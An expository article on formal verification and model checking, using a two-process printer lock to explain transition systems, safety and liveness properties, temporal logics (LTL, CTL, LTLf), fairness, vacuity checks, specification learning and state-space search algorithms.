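# Formal verification against temporal specifications: finding unsafe traces in software, hardware and learned policies

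## Modelling a system as states, actions and transitions

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The system may be a program, a circuit, a communication protocol, or a learned controller. The engineer describes it as a set of states and the transitions between them, writes the requirement in a logic, and then looks for either a run that breaks the requirement or a proof that no such run exists.

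Testing checks only the runs that the tester tries, by running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Katoen (2013), in *Introduction to Model Checking*, repeats the old warning that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence. The warning matters most for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a fault may appear in only a handful of them. Peer review of the code also misses defects. Katoen reports that it catches a median of about 60 per cent of them, and that subtle concurrency errors are among those that reviewers find hard to catch.

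A proof covers every run of a program at once. From the 1960s on, verification mostly meant constructing such a proof by hand, using axioms and inference rules for the program's statements. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe this as a great intellectual success that did not scale, because the work was tedious, a short program might need a long proof, and proofs for large programs were too hard to construct. Their own method, model checking, replaces the proof with a search. The engineer supplies the model and the requirement, and a program called the model checker works through the model's states.

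*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) pointed out that the usual notion of correctness, producing the right output at the end, ignores programs such as operating systems, which normally don't halt. It proposed specifying their correctness in temporal logic, a formal language for what holds always and what happens eventually. *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson), presented at a workshop in 1981, announced an algorithm that checks a finite-state program against a temporal logic formula, along with an experimental implementation on a DEC 11/70 at Harvard. *Specification and verification of concurrent systems in CESAR* (Queille and Sifakis, 1982) independently developed essentially the same method. The idea puzzled colleagues at first, and someone called it "disorienting", because logicians of the time wanted to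 know whether a formula is true in any structure at all and saw little interest in checking it against a given one. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) presented the method as a practical alternative to manual proof and to the mechanical theorem provers of the time.

### A lock with two processes

Suppose two processes share a printer that only one may use at a time. The part of each program that uses the printer is its critical section. A shared variable, the lock, is 0 when the printer is free and 1 when a process is using it. Each process is in one of three places: outside (n), past the test of the lock (t), or in the critical section (c).

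A state is the values of all the variables a model tracks at one moment. This model has three variables: the place of process 1, the place of process 2 and the lock. In the state (t, n, 0), process 1 has passed the test, process 2 is outside and the lock is 0. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible states. An action is a labelled step that takes the system from one state to another. The faulty version of the lock has three actions for each process. The corrected version has two, because it tests and sets the lock in one step.

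| Version | Action | Step | Condition | New value of the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | test | n to t | lock is 0 | unchanged |
| Faulty | set | t to c | none | 1 |
| Faulty | leave | c to n | none | 0 |
| Corrected | enter | n to c | lock is 0 | 1 |
| Corrected | leave | c to n | none | 0 |

A transition system consists of a set S of states, a subset I of initial states, a set A of actions, and a transition relation δ ⊆ S × A × S. This definition closely follows the one in Merz's *An introduction to model checking*. The triple (s, a, s′) belongs to δ when action a can take the system from s to s′. For the faulty lock, S has 18 members, I contains only (n, n, 0), and A has six labels, three for each process. Merz also requires every state to have at least one outgoing transition. The state (n, n, 1), in which both processes wait for a lock that nobody holds, has none. The usual fix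 is to add a "stuttering" action that leaves such a state unchanged.

A trace is a sequence of states and actions that starts in an initial state and follows δ at each step. Other authors say run, execution or behaviour. One trace of the faulty lock begins

(n, n, 0) –test₁→ (t, n, 0) –set₁→ (c, n, 1) –leave₁→ (n, n, 0)

and is harmless: process 1 comes, prints and goes. A state is reachable if it lies on some trace. Of the 18 possible states, 13 are reachable in the faulty version, with 24 transitions between them. The other five are the four in which the lock is 1 while nobody is in the critical section, and the one in which both processes are inside with the lock at 0, which cannot occur because whichever process entered last has just set the lock to 1. The state (c, c, 1), with both processes at the printer, is among the 13, since both can pass the test before either sets the lock. The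 corrected version has only three reachable states: (n, n, 0), (c, n, 1) and (n, c, 1).

### What a check can find

A property is a precise statement that is true or false of each trace. "The two processes are never both in c" and "process 1 enters c at some point" are two different kinds of property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the difference exact, treating a property P as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy it.

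P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Something bad has happened at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. For mutual exclusion, which the lock is meant to enforce, the bad thing is two processes being in their critical sections at the same time. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation in P. The good thing can always still happen, so only an infinite trace can violate the property. A continuation can be any sequence of states, including one the program could never produce, so whether a property is safety or liveness does not depend on the program.

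Some safety properties look like liveness properties. "Process 1 enters within ten steps" is a safety property because, after ten steps without an entry, nothing that happens later can satisfy it. Other requirements, such as "the program stops with the right answer", combine a safety property ("if it stops, the answer is right") with a liveness property ("it stops"). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

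Checking a model against a property has three possible outcomes: the property holds for every trace, the checker finds a trace that violates it, or the checker runs out of memory or time before reaching an answer. In the last case, Katoen advises trying to reduce the model and running the check again. Much of the skill in modelling is keeping the model small enough to check without making the other two results unreliable.

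### Choices the modeller makes

The modeller first decides which variables to keep. The lock model omits what the processes print, the speed of the processors and the time of day, none of which affects mutual exclusion. In harder cases, simplifying the model can hide errors. Merz, in *Model Checking*, works through a model of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which two parties, Alice and Bob, exchange three encrypted messages to agree on a shared secret over a network that an intruder can tap. To keep the model small, he allowed only three agents, limited Alice and Bob to one run of the protocol each, let the intruder remember only one message, and assumed that nobody can break the encryption. He notes that errors caused by interference between several runs of the protocol cannot appear in this model.

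The size of a step is also a choice, which Pnueli left to the user. A user may treat the statement y := f(y) as a single step, or, if worried that another process could write to y between the fetch and the store, split it into two steps that first copy y into a private variable and then store f of that copy in y. The two versions of the lock differ in this way. The corrected model describes the program well if the program uses a processor instruction that tests and sets a memory cell without interruption. But if the program reads the lock with one instruction and writes it with another, the model lacks the traces on which the program fails.

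Katoen gives his students a puzzle that illustrates the same point. Three processes share a variable x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, another subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the last sets x to 0 if x is 200. The students must decide whether x always stays between 0 and 200. It does if each test and the assignment after it form one step. If they are separate steps, the subtracting process can pass its test while x is 200, the resetting process can then set x to 0, and the subtraction takes x to −1. When in doubt, it is safer to assume small steps, but the model then needs more states because it has to represent every intermediate point.

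In state (t, t, 0) of the faulty lock, either process may move next. This is an example of nondeterminism, in which several transitions leave the same state and the model does not specify which one is taken. Nondeterminism represents whatever the modeller does not know or does not want to assume about scheduling. The checker has to consider all the alternatives, so a verdict of "safe" holds under any scheduler. For liveness, allowing every scheduler is too permissive. In one trace of the lock, process 2 takes every turn and process 1 never gets to the printer, and no lock could prevent that. Pnueli therefore required fair scheduling, under which no process that is able to move waits for ever.

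Nondeterminism also represents an environment whose behaviour the modeller cannot predict. In Merz's lift model, passengers are processes that may call the lift to a floor at any time unless it is already there. For the intruder in the protocol model, Merz lists the possible moves rather than scripting an attack, since a script would require the modeller to know the attack beforehand. At any moment the intruder could intercept a message and keep it or not, note any secret that it can decrypt, replay the stored message, or assemble a new one from the pieces it knows. The model checker SPIN then picks among these moves. It found an attack in a fraction of a second, on a protocol whose flaw had gone unnoticed for some 17 years after publication.

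### Adding chance

Nondeterministic choices have no probabilities attached, so a trace that needs a one-in-a-billion coincidence counts as much as one that occurs daily. If the modeller knows how often each outcome occurs, those frequencies can be worth including in the model.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition system in which an agent picks the action and the next state is drawn at random with known probabilities. For each state s and each action a available there, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that in the corrected lock the write that frees the lock fails 1% of the time. In state (c, n, 1) the action leave₁ then leads to (n, n, 0) with probability 0.99 and to (n, n, 1) with probability 0.01. The fault doesn't violate mutual exclusion, but from (n, n, 1) neither process can ever enter again, so neither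 can use the printer.

The agent in this example is the scheduler, which picks the process that moves. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, in the simplest case a function π from S to A. "Move process 1 whenever it can move, otherwise process 2" is a policy. So is a neural network that maps the positions and speeds of two aircraft to an advisory to climb or descend. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines which transition follows each state, so the probability of a finite trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under the first policy, process 1 enters and leaves repeatedly, and the probability that the lock still works after a hundred rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

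This kind of model assumes that the system changes in discrete steps. Pnueli thought it general enough for programs that steer robots, other engineering systems and even biological systems, as long as their evolution in time is discrete. An aircraft moves continuously, so such a model can only approximate its flight.

### Models with too many traces or too few

A model rarely has exactly the same traces as the real system. If it has extra traces, a violation found in the model may be impossible in the real system. If it lacks some, the real system may violate a specification that the model satisfies.

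An over-approximation contains all real behaviour and possibly more. For example, the corrected lock with 20 processes instead of two can be modelled using only the lock's value and the number of processes in the critical section, counted as 0, 1 or "two or more". This gives six abstract states. The lock and the count both start at 0, and when a process enters, both become 1. No other process can then enter, so the only possible step is for the process inside to leave, which returns both to 0. The count therefore never reaches "two or more". Every step the 20 real processes can take has a counterpart in this model, so no two of them can ever be in the critical section together, and the same argument works for 2,000 processes.

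Clarke and colleagues state the conditions under which this reasoning is valid. A function α maps each state of the full model to a state of the abstract one, and it must map the initial state to the initial state. Whenever the full model has a transition from s to s′, the abstract model must have one from α(s) to α(s′). A state and its image must also agree on the basic facts the property is built from (here, whether two or more processes are inside). Every trace of the full model then has an image among the abstract traces, and any property that holds on all abstract traces holds on all traces of the full model.

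An abstract model can have an unsafe trace even when the full system has none. Suppose the modeller discards the lock instead and keeps only the places of the two processes. In the abstract state (c, n), the model must let process 2 enter, because one of the full states with those places has the lock at 0, and process 2 could enter from that state. The abstract model therefore has a trace that ends in (c, c), although no trace of the corrected lock does. This trace is a spurious counterexample, a false alarm caused by the simplification, and the remedy is to restore some of the discarded detail. The modeller has to choose carefully what to discard, since six states were enough when they included the lock, but no number of places would be enough without it.

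An under-approximation contains only real behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. For example, if we model the faulty lock with 20 processes but keep 18 of them outside permanently, any violation between the remaining two is a violation of the full system, because the full system has that trace too. But a clean result proves nothing about the traces that the modeller left out. For example, the corrected lock is an under-approximation of the faulty one, with only those traces in which a process that passes the test sets the lock before the other can move. An engineer who modelled the faulty code as testing and setting the lock in a single step would therefore wrongly find it safe.

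The search can miss traces even when the model contains them all. To save memory, some checkers store a short hash code for each visited state instead of the state itself. If two states share a code, the checker treats the second one it reaches as already visited and doesn't explore its successors. Merz observes that such a checker may miss violations, but any error it reports is real.

Many models in practice drop some real traces and add some impossible ones, so neither verdict carries over automatically to the real system. A clean result may miss faults that the simplifications removed, and a violating trace may be an artefact of the model. Merz makes both points. After he repaired the Needham–Schroeder protocol, SPIN confirmed all the properties he had written, but he noted that this did not prove the protocol correct. He thinks such limits are why people regard model checking as a technique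 for debugging rather than for verification. This seems right for models simplified by hand, as his was, but it understates the result for the six-state lock, which is a proof.

### How the number of states grows

Each additional process triples the number of possible states in the lock model. Two processes give 18 states, ten give 118,098, and twenty give 2 × 3²⁰, or about 7 billion. In general, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. Researchers call this growth state explosion. Clarke and colleagues describe it as the major problem in model checking, and note that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

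With 20 processes, the corrected lock can reach only 21 of the 7 billion states, one with every process outside the critical section and one for each process that may be inside. The faulty lock can reach all but the 2²⁰ (about a million) states in which the lock is 1 and no process is inside, and the single state in which all 20 are inside and the lock is 0. At six bytes each, its reachable states would fill about 42 gigabytes, which a large computer can manage, but ten more processes would multiply the number of states by 59,049.

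Measurements on the lift, a less artificial system, show the same growth. To check simple safety properties, such as that the lift never leaves the range of legal floors, SPIN visited 6,151 states for four floors, 35,721 for five and 194,556 for six. The time rose from 0.38 to 9.79 seconds. Checking the liveness property that every call from the first floor is eventually answered took 288,395 states and 77 seconds at six floors. Merz estimates that each additional floor increases the overall computation required by about an order of magnitude. These times are from the computers of the time, but a faster machine can handle only another floor or two.

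### Languages for writing models

The engineer writes a short description in a modelling language, and the checker derives the transitions from it, because a transition relation of that size is impractical to write out by hand. Promela, the input language of SPIN, looks somewhat like C and describes parallel processes that communicate through shared variables or message channels. In SMV, the language of the checker of the same name and its successor NuSMV, the modeller gives each variable an initial value and a rule for its next value, which suits circuits. In TLA+, which Leslie Lamport built on the logic he had set out in *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1990), the modeller writes each action as a formula that relates the old values of the variables to the new ones. The PRISM language lets the modeller attach probabilities to the outcomes of a step, and so describe MDPs.

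## Writing the property to be checked

A model describes what a system can do, including unwanted behavior. The engineer separately writes a formula describing what the system should do. Most such formulas are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call LTL the de facto standard for such systems.

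### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas start from atomic propositions, facts that are either true or false in a single state. For the lock, c₁ means that process 1 is in its critical section, and c₂ means the same for process 2. Larger formulas combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and with operators that refer to later positions on the trace. For a trace with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the rules in Merz are:

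- An atomic proposition holds on the trace if it is true in s₀.
- X φ ("next φ") holds if φ holds on the rest of the trace from s₁ on.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds from some position k on, and φ holds from every position before k.
- F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: at no position does φ fail.
- φ W ψ ("φ unless ψ") abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Unlike "until", it allows ψ never to happen, provided φ then holds for ever.

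Mutual exclusion for the lock is G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂). Progress for process 1 is G F c₁, which means that at every position, process 1 is at the printer then or later, so it is there infinitely often. Swapping the operators gives F G c₁, which instead means that process 1 eventually reaches the printer and never leaves.

A model satisfies a formula if every one of its traces does, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. For example, the corrected lock satisfies neither F c₁, because process 2 may take every turn, nor ¬F c₁, because process 1 may go first.

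### Branching futures

Some requirements concern what remains possible, which cannot be determined from a single trace. Suppose again that the write that frees the corrected lock can fail, leaving the system in (n, n, 1), but that an operator may then reset the lock or leave it alone. The requirement "the system can always get back to its initial state" holds because a reset is always available, even on traces where the operator never performs one.

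Computation tree logic (CTL), the logic of Clarke and Emerson's 1981 algorithm, can express the requirement that from every reachable state, some path leads back to an initial state. A CTL formula is true or false at a state, depending on the whole tree of futures that branches from it. Each temporal operator comes with a path quantifier, A for "on all paths" or E for "on at least one path". The requirement is written AG EF init.

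No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF init. Deleting the operator's reset from the model removes traces and adds none, so every LTL formula that held on all the original traces still holds on those that remain. But AG EF init, which held in the original model, now fails because no transition leads out of (n, n, 1).

LTL can in turn express properties that CTL can't. Merz gives an example with three states, which we can read as the history of a printer. In q₀ the printer works, and it may stay there forever or move to q₁, where it is broken. From q₁ it must move to q₂, where a replacement works forever. Every trace satisfies F G works, since each one either stays in q₀ or ends up in q₂. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG works, is false because the trace that stays in q₀ never reaches a state from which a breakdown is impossible. Merz notes that this rules out only one candidate formula, and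 credits Lamport with the proof that no other CTL formula expresses the property. CTL* contains both LTL and CTL, and allows path quantifiers and temporal operators to mix freely.

### Finite traces

LTL is defined over traces that never end, but a plan ends when it reaches its goal, and a log ends when the recording stops. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines a version called LTLf, which keeps the syntax and changes the rules at the end of the trace. X φ is false in the last state whatever φ is, because there is no next state. F φ requires φ to hold by the last state.

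On a finite trace, G F c₁ means only that process 1 is in its critical section in the last state, because F c₁ must hold there too and there is no later state in which c₁ could be true. F G c₁ reduces to the same condition. An engineer who copied the progress property from a model to a log would be checking only whether process 1 was printing when the recording stopped.

Rules with a trigger keep a useful meaning. G (request ⇒ F reply) holds on a log if a reply follows every request before the log ends. An apparent violation needs checking, though, because the reply may have come just after the recording stopped. LTLf can't express some simple properties, such as a trace having an even number of states. De Giacomo and Vardi propose adding regular expressions to express these, which requires essentially no extra computation.

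### Four recurring patterns

Formulas soon become hard to write. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. Writing this in LTL takes five nested untils. They proposed a catalogue of templates that engineers could fill in, then collected 555 existing specifications from at least 35 sources and found that the catalogue covered 511 of them, or 92 per cent. Response rules were the most common, with 245 examples. Conditions that must hold throughout, or never, accounted for another 204.

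Dwyer and colleagues, or their students and collaborators, had written 304 of the 555 specifications in the survey, which could have biased the count. But the most common patterns ranked in the same order in the specifications by other people. The survey didn't test whether engineers who use the templates make fewer mistakes. The researchers believed so, but had only anecdotal evidence from teaching.

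Four patterns recur throughout verification:

| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The two processes are never both in the critical section | G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂) | safety |
| Precedence | No access before authentication | ¬access W auth | safety |
| Response | Every request eventually gets a reply | G (request ⇒ F reply) | liveness |
| Bounded response | Every request gets a reply within two steps | G (request ⇒ (reply ∨ X (reply ∨ X reply))) | safety |

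The precedence rule uses "unless" because it doesn't require anyone to log in. With "until", a trace in which no user ever appears would violate the rule. The formula also permits access in the same state as authentication. The stricter template of Dwyer and colleagues requires authentication in an earlier state.

Neither version restricts access after the first login. A trace in which a user logs in, logs out and then reads a file satisfies ¬access W auth, because the rule stops applying once the user has authenticated. If logging out should end the permission, the engineer needs a second formula, G (logout ⇒ (¬access W auth)). For such cases, Dwyer and colleagues give each pattern a scope, the part of the trace on which it must hold. About four in five of the specifications they collected applied to the whole trace.

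The bound in a bounded response property is a number of model steps. If the requirement is in seconds, the engineer needs either a model with clocks or a real-time logic such as signal temporal logic.

### Safety, liveness and the automaton that watches

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their proof shows how to construct both. For any property P, the safety part contains every infinite sequence whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a sequence in P. The liveness part contains every sequence that is in P or outside the safety part.

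A sequence that lies in both parts must be in P, since every other member of the liveness part is outside the safety part. The liveness part is a liveness property if every finite sequence has a continuation in it. If a finite sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in the liveness part. Otherwise, all its continuations are outside the safety part, which puts them in the liveness part by construction.

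For the property "process 1 stays out until the lock is free", or ¬c₁ U free, the safety part is ¬c₁ W free and the liveness part can be F free. The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. Proving safety means showing that every step preserves some condition, while proving liveness means showing that some quantity keeps decreasing until the required event happens.

Whether a property is a safety property also matters for the search. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) represents properties as Büchi automata, finite automata that read infinite sequences and accept those on which they pass through a marked state infinitely often. Any LTL formula has such an automaton. For a safety property with a deterministic automaton, the paper deletes every automaton state from which no marked state is reachable and marks all the others. The trimmed automaton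 rejects a sequence only if it reaches a point where it has no transition for the system's next state. If we add an error state and direct the missing transitions to it, the automaton becomes a monitor that enters the error state exactly when no continuation of the trace can satisfy the property.

The monitor for ¬access W auth has three states. It begins in "waiting" and moves permanently to "authenticated" when a login occurs. If an access occurs while the monitor is waiting, with no login in the same system state, it moves permanently to "error". Checking the property means determining whether the monitor can reach "error" when it runs alongside the system.

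Some safety properties have no finite monitor. For example, checking "there are never more replies than requests" requires a count that may grow without limit. LTL can't express such properties, so every safety property written in LTL has a finite monitor.

An error state would be useless in a monitor for G F c₁, because after any finite prefix of a trace, process 1 might still enter infinitely often. To refute the property, the checker must find a loop that the system can repeat forever without process 1 entering.

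### Fairness

The corrected lock has such a loop, in which process 2 takes every turn:

(n, n, 0) –enter₂→ (n, c, 1) –leave₂→ (n, n, 0) –enter₂→ …

Engineers exclude such traces by assuming that scheduling is weakly or strongly fair. An action is enabled in a state if the model allows it there. Weak fairness requires an action that stays enabled from some point on to occur infinitely often (F G enabled ⇒ G F taken). Strong fairness requires the same of any action that is enabled infinitely often, even if not continuously (G F enabled ⇒ G F taken).

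Weak fairness doesn't remove the loop. Process 1 can enter in (n, n, 0) but not in (n, c, 1), where the lock is set, so its entry is enabled only at every other state. Weak fairness doesn't require an action to occur if it keeps becoming disabled. Strong fairness removes the loop, because in the loop the entry is enabled infinitely often but never occurs. Weak fairness was enough for the lift in Merz, where it served to keep a process from staying inactive forever.

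In LTL, the engineer can put the fairness assumption into the formula and check "fair ⇒ property". If e₁ means "process 1 can enter", the formula for the lock is (G F e₁ ⇒ G F c₁) ⇒ G F c₁. It holds because every trace of the corrected lock returns to (n, n, 0) at every second step, so e₁ is true infinitely often. CTL cannot express strong fairness, so CTL checkers restrict the search to fair paths.

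The proof leaves most of the work to the scheduler. Since e₁ always recurs on this lock, the fairness assumption is equivalent to the progress property itself, and the lock contributes only the fact that it keeps becoming free. An ordinary scheduler that gives every process regular turns doesn't guarantee strong fairness, because process 1's turns might all come while process 2 is inside. If starvation would be serious, it is better to require more of the lock. Merz's example is one-bounded overtaking: when both processes are waiting, process 2 may enter at most once before process 1 does. With w₁ and w₂ for "waiting", this is

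G (w₁ ∧ w₂ ⇒ (¬c₂ W (c₂ W (¬c₂ W c₁)))).

It is a safety property, and a finite trace in which process 2 enters twice refutes it. The corrected lock would violate it, while a lock that serves waiting processes in order of arrival would satisfy it.

### Properties that pass for the wrong reason

A checker compares the model with the formula, so a model can pass even if the formula is wrong. About 10 of the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected were clearly wrong, because the formula either didn't match its prose description or made no sense. The true number may be higher, since some formulas had no description to compare them with.

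One common fault is vacuous truth. Suppose an engineer working on the faulty lock writes G (t₁ ⇒ F c₁), meaning that process 1, once past the test, eventually gets in. A colleague then corrects the lock by merging the test and the set into one step. No process is in place t any more, so the trigger never occurs, and the rule holds on every trace even if process 1 never gets in. Alpern and Schneider note that "leads to" rules in general hold on any execution where neither event happens. A rule with a limited scope likewise holds if the scope never begins.

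To test for vacuity, the engineer checks G ¬t₁, which should fail. A counterexample is a trace on which the trigger t₁ occurs. If there is none, the original property passed only because the trigger never occurs. For longer formulas, the engineer can replace one part at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still passes, that part had no effect on the result. Fairness assumptions need a similar test, because "fair ⇒ property" is true of every model that has no fair traces.

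Another fault is a missing requirement. For example, a lock that never admits any process satisfies mutual exclusion. To find such gaps, the engineer breaks the model on purpose and checks that some property fails. Removing the entry action should violate progress, and removing the test of the lock should violate mutual exclusion. If a broken model passes every check, a requirement is missing. This method finds only the gaps revealed by the changes the engineer thinks to try.

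Assumptions about the environment are harder to detect because they may not appear in the formula. Merz points out that no lock can guarantee both mutual exclusion and a grant for every request if the other process may keep the resource forever. The corrected lock seems to guarantee both only because its model gives a process no way to keep the resource. In (n, c, 1), the only possible step is for process 2 to release it. The progress property also assumes that process 1 will always need to print again. If it may not, the right requirement is G (w₁ ⇒ F c₁), which needs a model that distinguishes waiting from being idle.

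People who know the system can often spot such assumptions in a few sample traces. Someone who looks after printers would notice that a process leaves right after it enters in every trace, and would object that a paper jam could keep it from leaving. The engineer can then add the jam to the model, or state the assumption as G (c₂ ⇒ F ¬c₂) and find out who is responsible for making it true. Sample traces can also test the formula itself. A security officer who saw that a rule accepts the sequence login, logout, access would reject the rule, even if they couldn't read it.

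### Learning a specification from examples

Since writing formulas by hand is slow and error-prone, researchers have tried to learn them from traces. In the standard setting that Neider and Roy describe, the user supplies acceptable and unacceptable traces, and the program looks for the smallest LTL formula that holds on all the acceptable ones and none of the others. The size of a formula is the number of distinct subformulas in it. If the formula didn't have to be small, the problem would be trivial, because a long formula can list the points at which the examples differ. Such a formula overfits and gives no information about new traces.

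One family of methods searches with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a propositional formula can be made true. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner constructs a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when some LTL formula of size n fits the examples. The first satisfiable one gives a smallest LTL formula that fits. If some labels may be wrong, the learner can instead minimise the share of examples that the LTL formula misclassifies. Neural-network methods also search for formulas, but those in the survey do not guarantee that the result fits the examples or has minimal size.

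The smallest formula that fits the examples may still not express the intended property. For example, a learner might be given one good trace from the corrected lock, in which process 1 enters at once and leaves, and one bad trace from the faulty lock, in which both processes pass the test and then both enter. The smallest formula that separates them using only c₁ and c₂ is X c₁, which means that process 1 is in its critical section in the second state. This is true of the good trace and false of the bad one, but it has nothing to do with mutual exclusion. The learner needs more examples, with entries at different times and in different orders, before G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂) becomes the smallest formula that fits.

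Bad traces are also the hardest to get. Neider and Roy note that collecting them for autonomous vehicles and medical devices may be infeasible or may put people at risk. With good traces alone, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which every trace satisfies. One remedy is to limit the formula's size and, among the formulas within that limit that hold on all the good traces, choose one that has no strictly stronger alternative. This formula closely describes what the system has done so far, but it may rule out acceptable behaviour that is rare.

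*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems governed by chance, including trained policies. Each example is a whole model of how one policy behaves in its environment, and the learned formulas set thresholds on probabilities. In the paper's illustration, an agent should have at least a 0.9 probability of fetching coffee and taking it to an office, and at least a 0.9 probability of never running into a decoration. Such a formula can summarise how good policies differ from bad ones, but a person must already have judged which policies are good.

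Learning therefore can't replace that decision. If the faulty lock has run for a month without a collision and its owner labels all the logs as good, a learner may return a formula that accurately describes the faulty lock, including the state (t, t, 0), which is two steps from a collision. The examples also can't supply a requirement about events they don't contain. If no printer jammed that month, the logs give the learner no evidence about what the lock should do when one does.

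## Searching the model for a violating trace

The faulty lock violates mutual exclusion if some trace ends with both processes at the printer. With only 13 reachable states, a person could find such a trace by hand, but larger models need a systematic search. Search methods differ mainly in how they store states, which determines how large a model they can handle and what we can conclude when they find no violation. From here on, nn0 is short for the state (n, n, 0), and other states are shortened the same way.

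### Breadth-first search

The simplest method keeps a table of every state it has visited. It starts with the initial states, adds every state that is one transition away, then every new state one transition further on, and continues until it finds an unsafe state or nothing new. On the faulty lock it goes like this:

| Transitions from the start | New states | States found so far |
|---|---|---|
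| 0 | nn0 | 1 |
| 1 | tn0, nt0 | 3 |
| 2 | tt0, cn1, nc1 | 6 |
| 3 | ct1, tc1 | 8 |
| 4 | cc1 | 9 |
| 5 | cn0, nc0 | 11 |
| 6 | ct0, tc0 | 13 |
| 7 | none | 13 |

The unsafe state cc1 turns up after four transitions. If the checker notes, for each state, which state it came from, it can step back from cc1 to the start and print the trace:

nn0 –test₁→ tn0 –test₂→ tt0 –set₁→ ct1 –set₂→ cc1

Both processes test the lock while it is free, and then both set it. The search had already covered everything reachable within three transitions, so no violating trace is shorter. Three other traces are equally short, since either process can test first and either can set first.

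A checker looking only for a violation would stop at cc1. The later rows show how the violation can recur. When one process leaves, it sets the lock to 0 although the other is still inside, so the next process to test the lock finds it free. A second collision can occur only three transitions after the first (cc1, cn0, ct0, cc1).

This search takes time proportional to the number of transitions and memory proportional to the number of reachable states. Merz put the practical limit for searches that store reachable states one by one at between one and ten million states on the computers of his day.

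A checker can spend much of its effort on orderings that make no difference. Suppose two processes each take ten private steps, such as formatting a document, before they try to use the printer. There are 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, but since the steps don't affect each other, the checker could run one process to the end and then the other, visiting only 21. This is called partial-order reduction. Before it runs one process alone, the checker must establish that the steps this process can take next change no variable used in the property and are independent of every action of the other processes, including actions that are not possible yet. It must also not postpone the other processes for ever. If one process can repeat a private step endlessly, a careless reduction would follow that loop and never explore the other process. Merz reports that the technique can reduce the search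 dramatically for loosely coupled processes but is useless for tightly synchronised ones. The lock is tightly synchronised, because each process tests a variable that the other one writes.

### Searching for a loop

No single state can show that a liveness property fails. For example, a process might send jobs to a printer that sometimes jams. The process moves from "idle" to "waiting", then returns to "idle" after the job prints, or to "waiting" to try again after a jam. Every job must eventually print, which is written G (waiting ⇒ F printed).

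Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues (1990), in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, check a model against a temporal formula by negating the formula and building a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the negation. They then run the automaton alongside the model to look for a trace common to both, which would violate the original formula.

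The negation here is F (waiting ∧ G ¬printed), which holds if at some point the process is waiting and from then on no job prints. The automaton for it has two states, "before" and "never". In "before", it can read anything and stay in that state. When the process is waiting, the automaton can also move to "never". This move represents a guess that the wait will not end. In "never", the automaton can keep reading only while nothing prints. "Never" is the marked state, so the automaton accepts a trace if some sequence of its moves on that trace visits "never" infinitely often.

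Negating the requirement's formula before building the automaton adds one symbol to the formula. The alternative is to build an automaton for the requirement itself and then complement it, but the complement of a Büchi automaton with n states can need on the order of 2^(n log n) states.

Each state of the product pairs a model state with an automaton state, as in (waiting, before). At each step the automaton reads the model's current state and both move. Of the eight possible pairs, seven are reachable. A violating trace corresponds to an infinite run of the product that visits marked pairs infinitely often. Since there are only finitely many pairs, such a run must return to some marked pair, and the part between two visits can repeat forever. So if a liveness property fails on a finite model, there is always a counterexample with a finite stem followed by a loop. For the printer, the stem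 is "idle" and the loop is "waiting, jammed". The starvation of process 1 under the corrected lock has the same form.

To find such a loop, Courcoubetis and colleagues use nested depth-first search. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up to the last pair with an unexplored successor. Whenever it is about to back out of a marked pair for good, having explored everything beyond it, it starts a second search from that pair to look for a way back to it. On the printer, the first search might go through

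(idle, before) → (waiting, before) → (jammed, never) → (waiting, never) → (printed, never).

The last pair has no successors, because the automaton has no transition on "printed" from "never", so a second search from it finds nothing. The first search then backs up to (waiting, never), which has no other unexplored successor. The second search from there goes to (jammed, never) and back to (waiting, never), and the checker reports the loop. The trace it prints contains one more jam than necessary before the loop, because depth-first search doesn't look for the shortest path.

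All the second searches share one table of visited pairs, so together they visit each pair at most once. This saves a great deal of time, and Courcoubetis and colleagues prove that the searches still find a violation if one exists. A second search from a marked pair g can miss a loop through g only if an earlier second search, from another marked pair f, has already visited pairs on that loop. In that case f can reach g, yet the first search backed out of f before g. This is possible only if f lies on a loop of its own, so the search from f would already have reported a violation.

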